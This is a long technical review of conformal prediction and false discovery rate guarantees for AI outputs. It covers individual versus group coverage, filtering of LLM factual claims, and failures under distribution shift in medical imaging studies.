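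An output's *q-value* is the lowest target false discovery rate at which the procedure would still have approved it. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, show that this number systematically understates the chance that the particular output is false, because it averages the output with all the better ones. In their simulation of 3,000 tests, about half of the findings with a q-value near 25% were false. In another example, a finding with a q-value of about 6% had a local false discovery rate close to 20%.

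### What it takes to estimate the local rate

An FDR guarantee requires exchangeability but no model of the scores. The local rate is harder to estimate because few outputs have almost the same score as the one in question, so the estimate must also use outputs with neighbouring scores. According to Xiang and colleagues, this usually requires many cases, only mild dependence between them, and a distribution of p-values that is smooth or steadily decreasing. If the distribution is steadily decreasing, a smaller p-value never indicates a worse output.

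Soloff and colleagues also offer a procedure, called the *support line*, with a guarantee for the weakest discovery. It picks the $k$ that maximizes $\ell k/m-p_{(k)}$, where $\ell$ is the error rate the user tolerates for the last discovery, rather than the largest $k$ that meets the Benjamini-Hochberg limit. With $\ell=20\%$, the three cutoffs in the table give 0.086, 0.094 and 0.090, so the procedure would stop at 285 drafts and hold back the last 15.

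The chance that the last discovery is false is then at most $\ell$, provided the p-values are independent and those of false discoveries are uniform. If quality also falls steadily as p-values rise, the last discovery is the least promising one. The guarantee is again an average over batches, so the rate in a particular batch can be higher. For one set of assumptions and a 20% target, Soloff and colleagues calculate that the local rate at the cutoff stays below about 24% in 95% of batches of 1,000 tests. This bound falls to 21% for batches of 64,000 tests.

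Unmodified conformal p-values don't meet these conditions. They aren't independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration set, and they are discrete, changing in steps of $1/(n+1)$. Xiang and colleagues show that discrete p-values can break the guarantee in finite samples and that adding random noise can repair this, but the noise doesn't remove the dependence. In Soloff and colleagues' simulations, the error rate of the last discovery rose above its target as the correlation between tests increased. A hospital can still use estimated local rates to decide which drafts a radiologist should read first, but the FDR theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to those rates.

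### The misreading in medicine

Medical papers sometimes present an average guarantee as a statement about individual patients. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point to papers that describe the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction as "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. They compare this to a common mistake about 95% confidence intervals, in which people apply the 95% to the one interval they have computed. In both cases the percentage describes how often the method succeeds over many repetitions.

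One of the papers they name is *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (2023), by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues. Most of it does not depend on the disputed point. Banerji and colleagues object that developers build clinical AI to maximize average accuracy, which doesn't help a doctor whose patient asks, "Are you sure?" They want tools that show when a model is unsure and why, so that the doctor can order another test. They recommend conformal prediction because it replaces a single diagnosis with a shortlist that grows as the model becomes less certain. They also suggest adapting it so that serious diagnoses appear on the list even when they are less likely.

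These are reasonable requests, and conformal prediction meets some of them. The shortlist depends on the patient, and a long one is a useful warning. But the claim that the method provides "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual" is a problem, because the rigorous part is the coverage percentage, which is a population average like the accuracy figures that Banerji and colleagues criticize. The same 90% procedure can give one patient a list of every possible diagnosis, which is certain to include the right one, and give another patient an empty list.

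*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a hypothetical dermatology example in which coverage is 90% overall, but 92% for white patients, who make up 95% of the population, and 62% for black patients, who make up the other 5%. A black patient who applied the overall figure to themselves would put the risk of a miss at 10%, when it is actually 38%.

Several of the same researchers have since become more cautious. Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025) write in their review, *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*, that the statistical frameworks for rigorous personal assessments are still incomplete. Other papers still read the guarantee as applying to individual patients. The skin-lesion study *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* correctly calls the guarantee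 marginal, but then adds that each individual receives an uncertainty bound useful for personalized healthcare. The lung cancer study *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* presents conformal sets as a way to show how much confidence a prediction deserves for the individual patient. Its practical advice is sounder, since it treats an ambiguous set as a reason for closer monitoring or more tests. Kladny and colleagues want reporting standards that state what doctors and regulators can and cannot expect from such a tool.

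### Is every probability a group average?

A defender of average guarantees can reply that the critics want something no method could deliver. The patient's report is already right or wrong, so taken alone its chance of being wrong is zero or one. Any figure in between must come from a group of similar cases, and every patient belongs to many groups. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the *reference class problem*, a term from Hans Reichenbach.

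*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the reference class problem with an insurer who wants the probability that Alice will die within a year. The insurer could use the death rate among women of Alice's age, or among those who also share her blood pressure, job or vaccination history. Each choice may give a different answer, and a group defined by everything known about Alice contains too few people to estimate a rate. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) summarizes an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek that practically every interpretation of probability has some version of this problem. If he is right, the problem affects a doctor's own estimate as much as a conformal guarantee.

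Demanding that a figure be right for every group does not help either. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, discusses risk scores that are *calibrated* within groups such as races, meaning that among people in the group with a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. Hu disputes the conclusion, drawn by many writers, that a score then means the same thing for a person of either race. Hu argues that each person also belongs to other groups in which the score may be badly off, and that nobody has shown why race should be the group that determines what the score means. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because the cases that an imperfect one gets wrong are themselves a group. Among the hospital's 1,000 certified reports, the 50 wrong ones form a group with an error rate of 100%.

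Efron's brain data show how much a result can depend on which cases are analyzed together. Many of the findings from the whole-brain analysis lay near a peak about two-thirds of the way along his front-to-back measurements. When he analyzed the 1,956 locations around that peak separately, with a chance distribution estimated from those locations, none of them was significant. The same location could therefore be a finding when analyzed with the whole brain and with the front half, but not with only its close neighbours. Part of the change came from the different chance distribution, but choosing that distribution also involves choosing which cases to compare.

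Some reference classes are still better than others. Efron proves that ignoring a known, relevant feature increases a prediction's expected error, for many measures of error. In the hospital example, predicting a 5% chance of error for every report gives an average squared error of 0.0475. Predicting 2% for the majority and 32% for the minority lowers it to 0.0394. A hospital that knows the group rates but quotes 5% to a minority patient is giving a worse forecast than it could.

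Roth and colleagues point out that if two models give substantially different probabilities for many people, their average predictions also differ over some large group, and data from that group will show that at least one model is wrong. For example, if everyone's probability of error were 5%, we would expect five errors among the minority's 100 reports, so an audit that finds 32 refutes that belief. Correcting the refuted model and repeating the comparison leads to two models that agree on almost everyone, though this doesn't prove that they are right. Roth and colleagues suggest giving the remaining people extra expert attention or the benefit of the doubt, which is practical because there are so few of them.

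*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and denies that the reference class problem is a real problem, because one can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups of interest. Someone must still decide which groups those are, and Hu objects that people often do this without an argument.

The amount of data also limits the choice. With 32 errors in 100 reports, a 95% confidence interval for the minority's error rate runs from about 23% to 42%, which is wide but excludes 5%. Suppose ten of those reports barely passed the threshold and five of the ten were wrong. These ten are the closest comparison for a minority patient whose draft also barely passed, but their interval runs from 19% to 81%. The hospital can tell this patient that 5% is far too low, but it doesn't have enough data to say what the right figure is.

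## Can a guarantee hold for each individual?

A minority patient whose draft report barely passed the threshold would want a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. This requires conditional coverage, which no useful method can provide for continuous features without assumptions about the population. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that still protect groups. How difficult these are to provide depends heavily on the number of groups.

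### Why exact individual coverage fails

Suppose a method has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at every feature value, in every possible population. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that its intervals must then be infinitely long near any value that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Every value of a continuous feature, such as blood pressure measured to unlimited precision, is of this kind. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the result in this form, for almost all such values $x$:

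$$\mathbb{P}\big(C(x)\text{ has infinite length}\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The expected length is therefore infinite too. This holds in every population, including one where a simple formula predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

Vovk also shows that when the possible answers form a fixed list, each answer, however absurd, must appear in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With four options and a 90% target, the average set contains at least 3.6 options, which is no better than including each option at random with 90% probability.

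The proof compares two populations that the hospital cannot tell apart. Suppose that, with 1,000 calibration cases, the method gives patients near $x$ a reasonably short interval with probability greater than $\alpha$. If a group of patients around $x$ makes up only one in a million people, the chance that any of them is in the calibration set is about 0.1%. The second population is identical except that the outcomes in this group are scattered over an enormous range. The calibration data would almost always look the same, so the method would give the group the same short intervals about as often. In the second population those intervals nearly always miss, which pushes the group's miss rate above $\alpha$ and contradicts the assumption that the method works in every population. When the output is a list of diagnoses instead of an interval, the second population gives everyone in the group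 a diagnosis that the method leaves out too often.

A better model doesn't help, because the hospital has no past cases from the tiny group and no justification for drawing conclusions about it from similar patients.

Guaranteeing only marginal coverage also has a drawback, since methods that make the sets as small as possible may cover unusual patients too rarely. Lei and Wasserman illustrate this with a feature and an outcome that are unrelated and both follow a standard normal distribution. The feature carries no information about the outcome, so everyone should get the same interval. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the feature-outcome pairs is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. If the hospital reads its intervals off this disc, coverage is 97% for a patient with an average feature value and 56% for a patient two standard deviations away. Beyond 2.15 standard deviations,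 the set is empty.

### Covering every group above a certain size

A hospital might accept some inaccuracy for very rare kinds of patients. Barber and colleagues therefore ask for a weaker guarantee:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every group } G \text{ with a population share of at least } \delta .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, every group that makes up at least 10% of patients must have 95% coverage. There is an easy way to achieve this, which is to use ordinary prediction sets with marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$, or 99.5%. The proof takes one line:

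$$\alpha\delta\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}(\text{miss})\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}(\text{miss and } X\in G)\ \ge\ \delta\cdot\mathbb{P}(\text{miss}\mid X\in G).$$

If only 0.5% of all intervals miss, even a group that contains all of the misses has a miss rate of at most 5%.

The drawback is longer intervals. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, 99.5% intervals are 43% longer than 95% intervals, and they need at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19. Protecting every group above 1% of the population requires 99.95% intervals, which are 78% longer than 95% intervals and need at least 1,999 cases.

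Barber and colleagues' main theorem shows that, with continuous features, no method does essentially better. Their exact lower bound on average length also takes into account methods that give some patients an empty set at random and make the other intervals even longer. With normal errors, doing this doesn't shorten the average interval.

The requirement is so hard to meet because it includes groups that no doctor would name. When every patient has a unique feature value, a "group" can be any scattered collection of people. Suppose the population is a huge archive of records and 1% of the intervals miss. One group consists of all the patients whose intervals miss, plus enough others to make up 10% of the archive. Its miss rate is 10%, twice the 5% that the guarantee allows. Meeting the guarantee for this group requires reducing the overall miss rate to 0.5%. Hu's objection to calibration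 within every group rests on the same fact, that the errors themselves form a group.

Patients presumably care more about people similar to themselves than about arbitrary groups. Barber and colleagues therefore consider smaller families of groups, such as groups of patients within some distance of a given patient. They measure the richness of a family by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. For groups defined by distance, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one.

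With $n$ past cases, a VC dimension of $2n+2$ or more generally means the intervals must be as wide as if the guarantee protected every group above the size limit, at least if it must hold for all exchangeable data. For 1,000 cases and groups defined by distance, this happens at 2,001 features, and an X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176. Barber and colleagues give a method that comes close to the best intervals of its type when the VC dimension is well below $\delta n/(\log n)^2$. It computes a threshold for each group in the family and gives each patient the highest threshold among the groups they belong to. For $\delta=0.1$, the limit is about 2 with 1,000 cases and about 75 with 100,000. A hospital that defines similarity by six measurements may therefore need far more than 1,000 cases before this result applies.

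### Repeated values and smooth populations

The impossibility theorems don't apply to feature values that recur. Vovk notes that if many past patients have exactly the same recorded features as the new one, the hospital can calibrate on those patients alone. A hospital that records only sex and decade of age has about 20 possible combinations and could do this easily. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) draws the same contrast between discrete and continuous features for the related problem of estimating the average outcome at given feature values. Rounding turns any continuous feature into a discrete one, but the guarantee then holds only for the rounded value, so a 70-year-old gets a guarantee for people in their seventies as a group.

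Another way to avoid this problem is to assume smoothness. If patients with nearly identical features have nearly identical distributions of outcomes, the second population in the proof cannot exist, and the hospital can learn from similar patients. Lei and Wasserman divide the feature space into cells and calibrate within each. Coverage within a cell then holds without any assumptions. If the population is smooth enough and the cells shrink at a suitable rate as data accumulate, coverage also approaches the target at each individual feature value.

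This result applies in the limit of large samples, and small cells require a lot of data. With ten intervals per feature, six features produce a million cells. The hospital also has to assume smoothness without being able to confirm it from the data, because the two populations in the impossibility proof differ in smoothness but their data look the same.

### Calibrating each group separately

Naming the groups in advance requires no assumption about smoothness. The hospital calculates a separate threshold from each group's past cases, a method called *Mondrian conformal prediction*. The usual rank argument then applies within each group, so each group gets its own coverage guarantee.

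The groups can depend on the correct answer, even though nobody knows it for a new case, because the method tests each candidate answer against past cases that had that answer. Vovk tried this on 4,601 emails with a 5% error target. With one threshold for all emails, the prediction sets left out the correct label for 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight random splits. With a separate threshold for each class, both rates were just over 5%. In a hospital, the same method could guarantee that the prediction set includes "collapsed lung" for at least 95% of the patients who have one.

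At $\alpha=0.05$, a group with $n<19$ cases has fewer scores than the required rank $\lceil 0.95(n+1)\rceil$, so the method must return every possible answer for that group. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide patients into $2^{10}=1{,}024$ cells, so the hospital needs at least $1{,}024\times 19=19{,}456$ cases to have 19 in each cell, and that is enough only if they are spread evenly. If one cell contains one patient in 10,000, the hospital would need about 190,000 cases to expect 19 from that cell.

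Even 19 cases in a cell leave the threshold very uncertain. The threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, and when no scores tie, true coverage falls below 90% with probability $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. Across 1,024 such cells, about 138 would have coverage below 90% until the hospital recalibrated. Vovk suggests keeping the typical category above roughly 100 cases, which here would require more than 100,000 cases in total.

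### Overlapping groups and reweighted populations

Most people who want protection for women, for the over-seventies and for diabetics don't need a separate guarantee for each combination of the three. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, provide one that covers overlapping groups without splitting them into cells. They start from the fact that conditional coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ is equivalent to

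$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0\quad\text{for every function } f .$$

A non-negative $f$ gives each patient a weight. If $f$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, the equation requires correct coverage among women. If $f$ is 2 for people over 70 and 1 for everyone else, it requires correct coverage in a population where the ratio of older to younger patients is doubled. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) likewise treats coverage within a group as a special case of coverage in a reweighted population.

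Requiring the equation for every $f$ is impossible, but the user can choose a smaller class. A class that contains only constant functions gives ordinary marginal coverage, and larger classes come closer to conditional coverage.

The method of Gibbs and colleagues replaces the single threshold with a formula that sets a threshold for each patient. With the three groups above, the formula might be 0.50 for everyone, plus 0.05 for women, 0.10 for people over 70 and 0.08 for diabetics, so a diabetic woman of 75 gets a threshold of 0.73. The method fits the formula by *quantile regression*, which at $\alpha=0.05$ penalizes a threshold that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. With the best fit, about 95% of the scores in each listed group are at or below their thresholds. To treat the new patient the same way as the past ones, the method adds the patient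 to the data with a hypothetical score, refits the formula, and includes an answer if its score is no higher than the resulting threshold.

For a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of overlapping groups, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\ \le\ \mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G\big)\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X\in G)} .$$

Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 overlapping groups, one for each answer. With 10,000 calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of patients lies between 95% and 97%. A randomized version has exactly 95% coverage. Both guarantees still average over calibration sets.

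Computer scientists working on fairness call conditions of this kind *multiaccuracy*. A stricter condition, *multicalibration*, requires a system's stated probabilities to be calibrated within every listed group. Gibbs and colleagues compare their method with one by Jung and colleagues, which fits the same kind of formula but doesn't add the new patient to the data. In simulations, the Jung method's coverage could fall well below the target even with fairly large samples.

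The main difficulty is choosing the class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that the right one is usually unknown. It tested the method on distorted photographs and wildlife camera images, where the relevant changes were hard to describe as a class of functions, so it used a very general class. For such general classes, Gibbs and colleagues no longer guarantee the target coverage, but they provide an estimate of the coverage a user can expect under a given reweighting.

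### Groups that nobody thought to list

Correct coverage for each attribute can hide poor coverage for a combination of attributes. Suppose white women, white men, black women and black men each make up a quarter of the patients. If coverage is 90% for white women and black men and 100% for the other two groups, it is 95% for women, men, white patients and black patients. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to argue for finding groups automatically. Its method trains a neural network to search for a group with the lowest possible coverage, subject to a minimum size. It then combines the ordinary prediction set with sets calibrated on the groups the network found.

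Adding answers to a set cannot lower coverage, so the marginal guarantee still holds. Xu and colleagues also state a theorem that coverage holds within the learned groups, but this claim is harder to accept. The network finds the groups by searching the calibration cases without the new case, so the new case is no longer interchangeable with them. A group may look badly covered partly by chance. Xu and colleagues show that the gap between observed and true coverage shrinks when the groups are larger and the rule that defines them is simpler.

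Another approach groups cases by how likely the model is to be wrong. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, point out that sets with 90% coverage may fail in exactly the 10% of cases that are hard to diagnose. They therefore replace the full list of features with two numbers, the model's confidence and a *trust score*. The trust score compares the new image's distance from training images of the predicted class with its distance from training images of other classes. A low score suggests that the model's choice is wrong, and when the model's confidence is high, a low score may indicate overconfidence.

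Kaur and colleagues apply the method of Gibbs and colleagues to ranges of these two numbers. On photographs of skin conditions, this improved coverage across skin types without using skin-type labels. That could help hospitals that don't record skin type, but the improvement is an experimental finding. The guarantee covers only the ranges of confidence and trust.

Instead of listing groups, Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit how uneven coverage can be. Let $a(x)$ be the miss rate among patients near $x$. Their target is

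$$\big(\mathbb{E}[a(X)^k]\big)^{1/k}\le\alpha .$$

For $k=1$ this limits the ordinary average. Lee and Ren mostly use $k=2$, which limits the root mean square and so gives high local miss rates more weight. If the miss rate is zero for 90% of patients and 50% for the other 10%, the average is 5% but the root mean square is almost 16%. A root mean square of 5% allows a local miss rate of 50% for at most 1% of patients. Lee and Ren's guarantee needs no assumptions about the population and holds for finite samples, but it doesn't identify the patients with poor coverage. It also concerns smoothed rates, because the impossibility result would apply to exact rates at single points.

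### Language models: a lower but more accurate percentage

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) adapts the reweighting approach to filters that delete doubtful claims from a model's answer. The paper tests these filters on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which much better models have long since replaced.

One experiment used 8,516 generated short biographies and grouped the subjects by how often people had viewed their Wikipedia pages. A biography counted as a success if it had at most three false claims left after filtering. With a single threshold, the failure rate varied with the subject's popularity. Thresholds that depended on popularity held the rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

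Equal reliability can therefore leave some users with very little text. In an example from Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", and the older filter, at a fixed level of 90%, removed nearly all of its answer. Their method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and lowers the stated level as far as necessary. It kept almost all of this answer and lowered the level to 63%.

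The method learns from one part of the data what level each kind of question can support, then calibrates on another. The guarantee resembles multicalibration. For example, among questions in a listed group that receive a level between 70% and 80%, the share of answers without a false claim matches the average stated level. Cherian and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with 2,354 calibration and 500 test cases in each of 100 random splits. The stated levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. They also trained a better confidence score by combining four existing ones. At a fixed level of 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

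The 63% figure is more informative than a 90% label that fails on hard topics, but it leaves a 37% chance that something in the remaining medical advice is false, and it is still an average over similar questions. The accuracy labels were also weak, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, and a language model wrote many of those answers. Physicians wrote the reference answers for one subset of 201 questions.

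*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies similar ideas to sets of complete answers. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), samples several answers to a question, and a second model scores each one. CFC keeps the answers that pass a threshold, which is looser for questions that appear harder. The aim is to keep at least one correct answer, with the same probability for easy and hard questions.

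Ye and colleagues tested CFC with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (TriviaQA). They divided the mathematics questions into five groups by apparent difficulty and the general-knowledge questions into two. The shortened version of CFC cuts the list of answers after the best-scoring one. Another version, CFC-PAC, keeps the full list and adds a safety margin.

| Task and target | Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Answers per question |
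|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 95% | Fixed number of top answers | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| | One threshold for all questions | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| | CFC, shortened | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| | CFC-PAC, full list | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |
| TriviaQA, 80% | Fixed number of top answers | 81.6% | 69.7% | 1.75 |
| | One threshold for all questions | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
| | CFC, shortened | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 |
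| | CFC-PAC, full list | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.72 |

Adapting the threshold helped the hardest questions, raising worst-group coverage by about nine points on GSM8K and, with the full list, by 11 on TriviaQA. But worst-group coverage on GSM8K was still more than six points below the 95% target. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only reweightings that are quadratic functions of the difficulty score, because no such function picks out exactly one of the five groups.

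On TriviaQA, shortening the list pushed coverage below the target, since the best-scoring answer may be wrong while another answer on the list is right. On GSM8K, returning only the top-scoring answer to each question worked nearly as well for the worst group as CFC did, with fewer answers to read. Ye and colleagues also tried a threshold that adapts to difficulty without the conformal correction. It matched the worst-group coverage of shortened CFC on GSM8K and of CFC-PAC on TriviaQA, so adapting to difficulty seems to explain most of the gain there. In their simulated data, however, the correction raised worst-group coverage from 84.3% to 88.7%, against a 90% target.

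The high-probability theorem for CFC-PAC concerns coverage averaged over all questions, despite the word "conditional" in the method's name. It protects against an unlucky calibration set but not against poor coverage for one kind of question. The experiments group questions by difficulty, so the results don't show whether coverage is equal for different groups of users.

### False discovery rates within groups

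Comparable tools for the false discovery rate appear scarce. The methods described above for overlapping groups and reweighted populations all control coverage, while Conformal Alignment and COIN state their guarantees for all cases together.

Vovk's theorem also rules out a useful individual guarantee for released drafts. Suppose a hospital wants the probability that a draft is both released and wrong to be at most 5% at every feature value. We can treat releasing a draft as reporting the set {acceptable} and holding it back as reporting {acceptable, unacceptable}. By the theorem, the set must include "unacceptable" at least 95% of the time at almost every value of a continuous feature, so the hospital must hold back at least 95% of its drafts, even if all of them are perfect. A patient would want a stricter guarantee, that at most 5% of the drafts released at each feature value are wrong.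 Under that guarantee, the hospital can release essentially no drafts.

Group coverage guarantees don't solve the problem either, because the misses within a group can again be concentrated among the released drafts. If a group has 95% coverage and 20% of its drafts are released, a quarter of the released drafts could be wrong.

The hospital can still run the whole selection procedure separately in each group. The theorem behind Conformal Alignment then limits the false discovery rate within each group to 5%. Efron's work on splitting suggests that the combined rate also stays close to 5% when there are many releases. In the earlier example, where 32% of the minority's certified reports were wrong, separate calibration would hold back more of the minority's drafts and might release more of the majority's.

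This again requires more data. With 1,000 calibration cases and 500 new drafts, the procedure had to release at least 10 drafts or none. A minority with a tenth of both has 100 calibration cases and 50 new drafts, and the minimum is still 10, a fifth of the group's drafts. If one unacceptable calibration draft outranks the lowest-ranked released draft, the minimum rises to 20, or two-fifths. With fewer than 19 calibration cases in a group, the procedure can never release anything at a 5% target. With exactly 19, it must release all of the group's drafts or none, and it can release them only if each one outranks every unacceptable draft in the group's calibration set.

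## Do the guarantees hold on real patients and in real use?

Even a hospital that calibrates every group separately relies on exchangeability, the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. This assumption can fail in use. A second hospital has its own scanners, patients and reporting habits. Doctors may start using the system for a kind of image that was rare in the calibration set. When the vendor updates the model, the drafts and scores change for every patient at once.

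Users can also undermine a guarantee by adapting to it. Suppose a chatbot can answer half of the questions it receives acceptably. Its selection rule releases 90% of acceptable answers and 5% of unacceptable ones, so about 5% of the released answers are wrong. Users then learn to rephrase their question and try again when the rule withholds an answer. If the attempts are independent, after five attempts the rule will have released nearly all the acceptable answers but also 23% of the unacceptable ones. The share of wrong answers rises to 18%, even though the model and the threshold are unchanged.

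### When acceptable outputs become rarer

A change in the mix of cases can do even more damage. Suppose the same pass rates apply to a hospital's 500 X-ray drafts a day, so a fixed threshold releases 90% of the acceptable drafts and 5% of the others. When half of the drafts are acceptable, about 5% of the released drafts are errors. If a change in the hospital's patients lowers the acceptable share to 10%, that figure rises to 33%, even with the same pass rates.

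The damage is smaller if the hospital reruns the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on each day's drafts, even with the old calibration set. In the table, rerunning it with a 5% target gives a stricter cutoff, which passes 60% of the acceptable drafts and 0.66% of the unacceptable ones.

| | Before the change | After, fixed threshold | After, procedure rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable drafts | 250 | 50 | 50 |
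| Unacceptable drafts | 250 | 450 | 450 |
| Acceptable and released | 225 | 45 | 30 |
| Unacceptable and released | 12.5 | 22.5 | 3 |
| Share of errors among released | 5.3% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

The procedure's estimate of the share of errors depends on how many of today's drafts lie above the cutoff. When acceptable drafts become rare, fewer drafts lie above the cutoff, so the estimate rises and the procedure sets a stricter one.

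Only the expected number of bad drafts, which comes from the calibration set, is out of date. About 0.33% of the calibration cases were bad drafts that scored above the new cutoff, so the procedure's estimate is 1.65 bad drafts among 500, which is 5% of the 33 it releases. But half of the calibration drafts were bad, compared with 90% of today's, so the true expected number is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as large.

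In general, let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of unacceptable drafts in the calibration set's population and in current use. If unacceptable drafts still receive the same range of scores and the cases are independent, the earlier proof gives

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le \alpha\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

Each draft contributed at most $\alpha/m$ to the false discovery rate under the old conditions, and it is now $\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$ times as likely to be unacceptable. This ratio can be large for a good model. If 5% of drafts were unacceptable at calibration and 20% are now, the false discovery rate can reach four times the target. COIN and other methods that set one threshold in advance don't guarantee even this limit.

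The bound also fails if the scores change. Suppose a new scanner makes bad drafts four times as likely to score above any given cutoff. Combined with the change in the mix, this can raise the error share to 7.2 times the target, or 36% instead of 5%. Rerunning the procedure doesn't reveal the problem, because bad drafts with high scores get small p-values, just as good ones do.

### Patients similar to the calibration cases

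Medical studies generally find coverage close to its target when the test patients come from the same source as the calibration patients. In an early example, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022), Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues trained a neural network on prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial. They tested it on 794 biopsies from 123 other men in the trial, prepared in the same laboratory and digitized on the same scanners. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the system gave a single answer, "benign" or "cancer", for 619 biopsies and flagged the other 175 for a pathologist. One of the 619 answers was wrong, a cancer labelled benign. Without conformal prediction, the network made 14 errors.

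The 99.9% figure is weaker evidence than the error count. Standard split conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration cases to rule out any answer at that level, and the study had 837. One error in 619 is also consistent with a true error rate as high as 0.9%.

Grading the cancers on a five-point scale was harder. Sets with an 80% target missed the reference grade in 18% of cases, within the permitted 20%, but only 37% of the cancers got a set containing just the correct grade. Experts also disagree about grades. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the 80% sets contained 83% of the individual grades they assigned.

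In a more recent study of blood cells, coverage fell slightly short. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. Chance could easily explain these gaps if the images were independent. But the 1,282 calibration images came from only about six patients and the 3,205 test images from 16, and images from one patient are likely to resemble each other. Mehmood and colleagues sensibly kept each patient's images together when they split the data. They also argue that exchangeability holds because they didn't use the calibration images for training. That is necessary but not sufficient, because a new patient's cells may differ from those of the six calibration patients, however many images each of the six provides.

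The model was right on about 99% of the test images, so prediction sets with lower targets added little to its first choice.

Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, asked whether the other labels in a prediction set make sense. They classified small image tiles of cervical smears from a rural hospital in Kenya as normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact. Four experts labelled each of the 438 test tiles, which came from 25 slides. With a 90% coverage target, two of the three conformal methods included the experts' majority label in the prediction set for 91% to 94% of tiles, depending on the neural network.

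But the sets matched the labels the experts had given for only about a third of the tiles. With those two methods, 20% to 27% of the labels in an average set were ones no expert had chosen. The sets also left out more than a quarter of the labels that at least one expert had chosen. None of this violates the guarantee, which covers only the majority label. But it matters to a doctor who reads the set as a list of plausible diagnoses, because a set that contains the right answer can still lead the doctor to investigate something no expert would consider.

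The third method covered only 81% to 86% of tiles, too far below 90% to be chance if the tiles were independent. The other two methods add up probabilities and include the label that crosses the threshold, so they tend to cover more than necessary. The third uses the simple probability score, which has no such margin. The same mismatch between calibration and test slides may therefore have affected all three. For instance, high-grade abnormalities made up 4% of the calibration tiles and 9% of the test tiles.

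### New scanners and new hospitals

Olsson and colleagues also isolated the effect of the scanner by digitizing the same 449 slides on two machines, training the network on images from one and testing it on images from the other. The error rate exceeded the permitted rate at every confidence level. It was also too high on slides from two other hospitals, which used different laboratories and scanners.

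A recent kidney disease study found a much larger failure. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five standard models on part of a dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, and calibrated their prediction sets on another 60 patients from the dataset. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on 61 other patients from the same hospital, against a target of 90%. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, it ranged from 21% to 25%.

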